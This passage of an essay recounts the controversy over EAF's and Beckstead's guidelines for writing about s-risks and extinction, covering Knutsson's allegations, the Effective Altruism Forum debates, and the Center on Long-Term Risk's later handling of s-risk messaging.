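Knutsson describes several occasions when EAF's managers tried, or seemed ready to try, to influence what others wrote. One concerned his own paper on world destruction. The journal accepted it on 18 July, the day Torges sent him the guidelines. On 26 July Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract, and offered to help. Knutsson said no, adding that he reacted negatively to the question and that the publisher was already typesetting the paper. Torges let the matter drop, and the paper appeared under its original title.

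The request shows that EAF was willing to apply its guidelines to a peer-reviewed paper by a university employee. But Torges asked only about how the paper was presented, and he was writing to someone whom FRI still listed on its website. Knutsson admits that another person also suggested a late change and that he didn't find that suggestion especially problematic. Torges's question bothered him because of the recent agreement with Beckstead, who he thinks would have liked the paper edited or not published. Knutsson has no evidence that Beckstead knew of the request.

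In September, Vollmer told Knutsson about a conversation with someone who was about to post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Vollmer said he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. The poster was the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* (2019), Ngo names Knutsson in the first sentence, quotes his thought experiment about killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings, and asks utilitarians whether they accept the conclusion.

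In the discussion that followed, Shulman, who had endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, rejected the conclusion and said that other people had good reason to keep anyone who would act on it from gaining power. He thought this applied even more strongly to negative utilitarians, because they see no intrinsic good in any life. Knutsson answered at length that the problem extends to many moral views that put great weight on the far future. Vollmer's remark therefore shows a willingness to discourage one way of framing the subject, though an argument against classical utilitarianism still went ahead. It can't show how often EAF discouraged people, because there is no record of the posts they decided not to write.

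Torges also contacted a philosophy professor after Knutsson mentioned the professor's seminar to him. Knutsson doesn't name the professor, but the title and abstract he gives match *Pessimism about the Future* (2019), a seminar the Oxford moral philosopher Roger Crisp gave in Stockholm on 10 April. Crisp argued that it is "not unreasonable" to believe that extinction would be good overall. Knutsson doesn't know what Torges said to the professor. He wouldn't object to a warning about how extremists might read the argument, but he worries that Torges tried to silence or edit it.

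If so, Torges failed, because Crisp went on to write a paper, also called *Pessimism about the Future*, which cites work from as late as 2022. It begins with an asteroid that will destroy all sentient life on Earth. Crisp argues that an hour of severe torture by electric shock may be so bad that no amount of happiness, achievement or beauty could make up for it. If that is right, and the future contains such torture, the asteroid's impact would be good overall. Crisp claims only that this view is at least as reasonable as the alternatives. He then asks whether someone who alone could deflect the asteroid ought to do so, which is close to what EAF least wanted readers to think about. The caution of his claim isn't evidence that he was pressured, because the seminar abstract already used the phrase "not unreasonable".

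The most serious episode has the weakest support. Knutsson writes that he "was told essentially" that he could probably get funding in the future if he followed the guidelines, but he doesn't say who told him or quote the words. EAF did have money to give. Its fund made six grants worth $221,306 in 2019 and had another $600,000 that it had not managed to spend. EAF also listed grantmaking among the uses of Open Philanthropy's money, although Open Philanthropy mentioned only research and general operations. The remark may have been a bribe, or someone at EAF may have been explaining the rules to a possible applicant, since Knutsson understood that the guidelines bound everyone EAF funded. The two would sound much alike, and either would give a researcher short of money a reason to avoid pessimistic conclusions.

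### The reaction on the Effective Altruism Forum

The day after Knutsson published his essay *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them* (2019), someone else posted a link to it on the Forum, where most of the comments were hostile. Peter Hurford, a longtime member of the movement, thought it very reasonable to have guidelines that avoid encouraging people to end the world. He criticised Knutsson for making almost no attempt to check his claims, for giving the accused no right of reply, and for publishing confidential correspondence. Another commenter saw nothing shocking in organisations setting ethical standards for how they share research. A third, who generally favoured public criticism of effective altruist organisations, thought a better-researched piece a third as long could have been valuable.

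Hurford's defence covers only part of what EAF asked for. EAF also wanted writers to say less often that the future will be bad overall, which many can do without encouraging anyone to end the world. EAF had not yet published its guidelines, so most readers had to judge them from Knutsson's account. Commenters hardly discussed the grant, and Knutsson expanded that part of his essay after the discussion had begun.

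Commenters were more divided over reading lists. Knutsson sees the guidelines as part of an older habit of citing allies and leaving out opponents. His main example is a syllabus from the Centre for Effective Altruism whose section on the far future listed seven texts, three by the Centre's trustees and none by pessimists such as David Benatar. Hurford thought it normal for people to build a syllabus around their own side's work. An anonymous academic replied that scholars are supposed to represent opposing views fairly. Knutsson also notes that several of the authors EAF suggested citing had written or endorsed the companion guidelines. This is weaker evidence than the syllabus, because EAF's list was for pessimists who needed sources for the other side, and these authors had written much of the relevant work.

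Knutsson replied to his critics in later versions of the essay. He agreed that researching accusations before making them public is important, but said that he lacked the time and had marked his suspicions as suspicions. He said that if he had held himself to a higher standard, he might never have published at all. He did not expect honest answers from many of the people he criticised. He was also afraid that word of a critical essay might reach someone willing to use violence to protect the far future, and thought it safer to publish quickly. Hurford did not believe that Knutsson was in danger and called this reasoning irresponsible. Knutsson accepted that people should not normally share private messages, but made an exception for exposing possible corruption.

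He also pointed out that in 2018 he had shown an earlier draft to the people who later wrote EAF's guidelines. The guidelines did not exist yet, so those people had no chance to answer the charge about the grant. When he did put the charge to EAF and Open Philanthropy, he learned nothing, which supports his view that asking first would not have settled much. But people are less likely to answer someone who has just accused them in public.

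## Whether the exchange was fair, and what happened to s-risk messaging afterwards

Michael St. Jules, a Forum member interested in asymmetric views, questioned the terms of the exchange in a comment on EAF's plans for 2020. St. Jules had thought EAF's guidelines were a one-sided compromise made in return for grants, and was pleased to learn that Beckstead had written a companion set, but on reflection the trade still looked uneven to St. Jules.

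St. Jules argued that people who weigh happiness and suffering equally already have a reason to avoid futures full of suffering, so asking them to mention such futures is not much of a compromise. EAF's writers, by contrast, would have to stress moral uncertainty, cite arguments against their own moral views and soften how they framed arguments such as the one about world destruction. St. Jules also asked whether Beckstead's text named any suffering-focused view. Vollmer said it did not, but that it mentioned flawed futures and s-risks.

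Vollmer nevertheless considered the two sets "fairly similar", because both asked writers to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's main concerns while representing their own views honestly. He expected balanced writing to win over more effective altruists, but was less sure how people outside the movement would react. He said that EAF's recent workshops and shared drafts had drawn far more engagement than its older essays on suffering-focused ethics, but workshops and essays differ in much more than balance. He also reported that most of the people EAF had consulted were in favour, which is weak evidence because EAF admitted in the same plans that it had not sought feedback systematically.

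After EAF published the texts, St. Jules granted that the arrangement "might be fair anyway". Beckstead was asking some writers to discuss problems they might otherwise have ignored because they expected well-being to far outweigh any astronomical suffering. St. Jules still saw a difference between discussing the other side's practical concerns and publishing arguments against one's own moral views.

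### Testing the objection against both texts

How much an optimist concedes by mentioning s-risks depends on their forecast. Althaus and Gloor attributed to some prominent effective altruists an expected ratio of happiness to suffering of a million to one. If survival brings 1,000,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, then on a symmetric view abolishing all the suffering gains 1 unit, while cutting extinction risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 999,999, or about 10,000. A writer with this forecast who devotes a paragraph to s-risks is making a real concession. A writer who expects 82 units of happiness to 20 of suffering concedes much less, because on that forecast making a surviving civilisation less likely to go wrong is already well worthwhile.

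The two texts treat moral arguments less evenly than Vollmer's reply suggests.

| | EAF's guidelines | Beckstead's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Moral uncertainty | Consider emphasising it | Highlight it |
| The other side's practical priorities | Consider acknowledging work on extinction and flourishing | Acknowledge flawed futures and, where appropriate, ideas for reducing astronomical harms |
| The writer's own moral premises | Include some of the best arguments against them | Point out those that suffering-focused readers might reject |
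| Popularity of the opposing arguments | Mention it, if appropriate | No request |
| The writer's overall forecast | Preferably leave out that the future could be bad overall | State the assumptions behind it |

Vollmer was right about moral uncertainty and practical priorities, where the two sets of guidelines ask nearly the same of writers. But writers following Beckstead's advice can call many flourishing generations very valuable as long as they say this is an assumption, while a writer following EAF's advice who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for torture should also present the case against that view. Beckstead tells writers not to cite work they consider undeserving, so an optimist with a low opinion of the literature on negative utilitarianism can leave it out. Vollmer and colleagues let writers choose their sources but still want strong opposing arguments in the text. For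 writing about near-term suffering, they suggest a framing such as "everyone agrees suffering is bad" instead of explicitly mentioning suffering-focused views, whereas Beckstead does not suggest that anyone avoid naming their moral outlook.

A bargain can be fair even if the duties are unequal. The organisations that endorsed Beckstead's text produce much of what newcomers to effective altruism read, so one sentence about s-risks in their material might do more for EAF's cause than an essay by EAF. EAF also believed that pessimistic writing carried a special risk of violence, which would justify extra care.

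Suffering-focused writers outside EAF had less reason to be satisfied. Vollmer and colleagues told them, "your actions contribute to the extent of the reciprocation", so their restraint was part of what EAF could offer. Yet the research retreats, donors and senior advice that EAF hoped for would mostly benefit EAF and people working on s-risks. A philosopher who mainly wanted to argue that extinction might not be bad would give up a great deal and get little back.

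### The argument resumes in 2021

St. Jules returned to the subject in April 2021, in a Forum discussion of strong longtermism. The starting point was that people who find a way to affect the far future may still be unable to tell whether the effect is good. St. Jules argued that if influential organisations are biased against writing about how the future could be bad, their readers will underestimate the risk that work to prevent extinction backfires. St. Jules linked to Knutsson's essay as evidence. Another commenter found the claim plausible but the essay "very unconvincing and strange".

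St. Jules then relied on the guidelines themselves, linking to the earlier exchange with Vollmer. EAF's side must discuss competing moral views and the other side need not, so the norms favour views on which extinction is bad. The advice not to say that the future could be bad overall also favours these views. This bias can arise even if every published sentence is true. Someone who always sees the asymmetric view with a rebuttal and the symmetric view without one will tend to think the symmetric view is stronger.

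St. Jules also gave an example from an article featured on 80,000 Hours' key ideas page. The article criticised the view that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad. If that view were right, the article argued, creating a person with an amazing life would be no better than creating one whose life is barely worth living, which seems bizarre. St. Jules replied that some published asymmetric views avoid this conclusion. For instance, such a view can hold that nothing is lost if nobody is born, but that if someone is going to be born, the better life is the better choice. The article cited no positive case for the asymmetry, and St. Jules had complained about this more than a year before.

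This criticism of the article is fair, but it doesn't show that 80,000 Hours broke its side of the bargain. An article that argues against the asymmetry already shows readers that the question is open, and Beckstead's guidelines don't require it to also present the best case for the asymmetry. St. Jules had pointed out this gap in the guidelines.

Even so, St. Jules was not sure that EAF's guidelines were bad overall, and found the arguments for them plausible. St. Jules agreed that pessimists should not try to cause extinction, except possibly by persuading people, through civil discussion, to give preventing it lower priority. But the guidelines ruled out some ways of doing that. Vollmer had earlier said that such advocacy seemed fine, but the most direct reason to give preventing extinction lower priority is that the future could be bad overall, and EAF's text recommends leaving that out.

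The other commenter also made a concession, accepting that Knutsson's essay contained some decent evidence of bias, but still thought it overstated its case and included points not worth making. This person wanted longtermists to stop using "existential risk" to mean only extinction risk and to acknowledge s-risks more often, but thought the community was already moving that way.

### What EAF reported gaining

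EAF merged its s-risk work in 2020 under the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In its plans for that year, CLR said it expected Beckstead's guidelines to bring more outside experts into its research and to improve the coverage of s-risks in popular effective altruist material, citing the 80,000 Hours job board and earlier edits to a text called "The Long-Term Future" as examples. It expected its own guidelines to attract more interest from major funders, and it counted the $1 million grant as part of that interest. Torges had also told Knutsson about EAF's input on 80,000 Hours material and Ord's book. The plans also reported that the 21 researchers at the May 2019 workshop near San Francisco rated the content 4.3 out of 5 on average and the logistics 4.5.

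These ratings show that participants liked the workshop, but they don't measure what the guidelines achieved. The workshop took place two months before Torges sent the two texts to Knutsson, so if the guidelines helped at all, it was probably through the goodwill built by working on them together. In 2019 EAF also moved to London to be nearer other researchers, concentrated on conflict between AI systems and wrote a technical research agenda, any of which could have made collaboration easier.

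The following year is no better a test of what EAF gained from the guidelines. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) cancelled its workshops because of the pandemic, and its staff instead gave talks at 80,000 Hours, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and four academic research centres (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). That is impressive access for a team of about ten, but EAF had spent years visiting other research groups before the guidelines existed, so it is unclear how many of these invitations CLR would have received without them.

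### The review and the extension

Vollmer had presented the guidelines as a trial. He told St. Jules that EAF would reassess them at the end of 2020 and adjust them or, in the worst case, discontinue them. Vollmer left the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in June 2020, and at the end of that year CLR reported that it had postponed the evaluation "by a few months".

The next update came in early 2022, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. After talking to Open Philanthropy staff, CLR had decided to extend its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. It had put fewer resources into the reassessment than it wanted to and planned a more thorough effort that year. CLR gave no reason for the extension and no terms apart from the date. It also did not say whether Open Philanthropy had asked for the extension or whether Beckstead's endorsers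 had renewed anything in return.

The consultation shows that Open Philanthropy's opinion of the guidelines still mattered to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) two years after the grant. Money is not an obvious explanation. The two-year grant had presumably ended or nearly ended, and CLR credited its good financial position mainly to a newer funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. CLR may still have hoped for more funding from Open Philanthropy, or it may have consulted Open Philanthropy simply because the agreement was joint.

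CLR does not seem to have said publicly whether it renewed the commitment or let it lapse at the end of 2022, or what the thorough evaluation found. The status of Beckstead's guidelines is just as unclear. In 2021, St. Jules was already unsure whether either set of guidelines was current.

### Whether CLR muted its message

CLR continued to write about s-risks. DiGiovanni, in CLR's introduction for beginners, says openly that many future beings could have lives dominated by severe suffering. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* still describes the organization's purpose as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI in order to reduce s-risks. While the commitment was in force, CLR also listed among its grantees' publications a critique by DiGiovanni of the claim that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value, so the guidelines evidently did not prevent that argument from being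 published.

CLR did restrict how widely it spread its message. In a footnote to its review of 2021, it wrote that it considered "raising the salience of s-risks as potentially harmful" and therefore left much of its research unpublished. It didn't say what the harm would be. It may have worried that a detailed account of how an AI system could use suffering as a threat might help someone build such a system. That would differ from the worry that motivated the guidelines, which was about violent pessimists.

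According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), the community of people working on s-risks grew only modestly, and CLR's outreach tools were limited because "we are careful in how we communicate about s-risks". It relied instead on private conversations, holding more than 70 calls and meetings in 2021 and over 150 in 2022. CLR guessed that five to ten of the people it met in 2022 might become really valuable members of the community. It planned to look into mass outreach among effective altruists, and expected growth to stagnate otherwise. This is the best evidence that caution kept the field small, but CLR does not attribute its caution to the guidelines. It was also short of staff and had just cut its 2023 budget by 30%.

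The agreement with other longtermists may have had a more lasting effect on the definition of an s-risk. In September 2019, Vollmer and colleagues were already working on a new definition that would cover only the most important scenarios. Gloor later explained that he and his colleagues had changed the definition while coordinating with longtermists who are not suffering-focused. Under the old wording, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants sometimes had headaches could count as an s-risk, which might suggest that someone ought to prevent the utopia. The new wording requires the suffering to be significant compared with all expected future suffering. This makes the term less alarming to optimists, but also more useful to people deciding what to work on.

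Some of CLR's work also spread under the name "cooperative AI", which does not mention suffering. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can cooperate and avoid destructive conflict. With advice from CLR, the Center for Emerging Risk Research committed $15 million to a foundation for the field and gave $3 million for a related laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. This fits EAF's advice to concentrate on practical measures, though researchers who want to work with computer scientists would probably choose such a name anyway.

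### Why so few people work on s-risks

After the release of GPT-4, Dawn Drescher asked readers of two online forums why so few of them prioritised s-risks from AI. In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, Drescher guesses that perhaps a tenth as many people work on s-risks as on alignment, and argues that s-risks are more important and easier to reduce. Drescher reasons that rival AI systems would voluntarily adopt a good method for avoiding conflict because each would gain from it, whereas most possible AI systems would resist having human values imposed on them.

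One of many answers Drescher considered was that some people might discuss s-risks only in private, for fear of inspiring negative utilitarians to destroy the world. This was close to EAF's reasoning. Drescher thought the concern was greatly exaggerated, since nobody avoids talking about happiness for fear that a classical utilitarian might kill and replace everyone. The people who replied mostly gave other reasons for their own lack of interest.

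Many people have different values. Drescher would accept one second of extreme suffering only in return for about ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300 million. In a similar discussion, another person said they would usually rather endure an hour of the worst pain than lose three hours of life. Changing how CLR writes about s-risks is unlikely to close a gap that large.

Others thought s-risks were too unlikely because hardly anyone would want an AI system to create suffering. The usual answer is that a system might threaten suffering to get something else. But as one reader pointed out, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips would not respond to a threat of torture. Such a threat works against a system that at least partly shares human values, so the danger depends on a fairly specific kind of future.

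In an appeal to alignment researchers, Gloor, who helped write EAF's guidelines, said that people began studying s-risks because such outcomes would be so bad, not because anyone had found a promising way to prevent them. Reducing s-risks seems to require forecasts about a world that advanced AI has already transformed. He thought researchers could avoid some of this difficulty by shaping the goals of the first powerful AI systems, for example by making sure they have no malicious or recklessly aggressive motives. But this requires a detailed understanding of how such systems work, and the s-risk community had not specialised in that.

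The Center on Long-Term Risk received 67 applications for its first summer fellowship in 2020 and made 11 offers, so a shortage of interested people is at most part of the problem. The field is probably also short of money, supervisors or applicants with the right skills.

The fear of putting audiences off exists independently of EAF's guidelines. When the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate in 2025 on whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the futures in which humanity survives, one participant objected to holding it in public. This person thought that weighing extinction against other outcomes would alienate potential allies and make effective altruists look out of touch, for little practical benefit. The objection did not concern violence. The debate went ahead, and someone contributed a new journal article in which Knutsson concludes that people should prevent extinction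 only by means that do not increase s-risks or severe misfortunes for individuals.

Longtermists have since moved towards part of what Beckstead recommended. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a significant shift over the last few years towards risks from AI that would not kill everyone. The explanations she suggests include more promising alignment research, the speed of AI progress and worries about government in the United States, but none involves the guidelines. Commenting on her post, MacAskill reported that 16 people surveyed at a meeting on existential security had ranked the concentration of human power through AI first among nine causes, just ahead of misaligned AI. The nine included the welfare of AI systems, but not s-risks as a separate cause.
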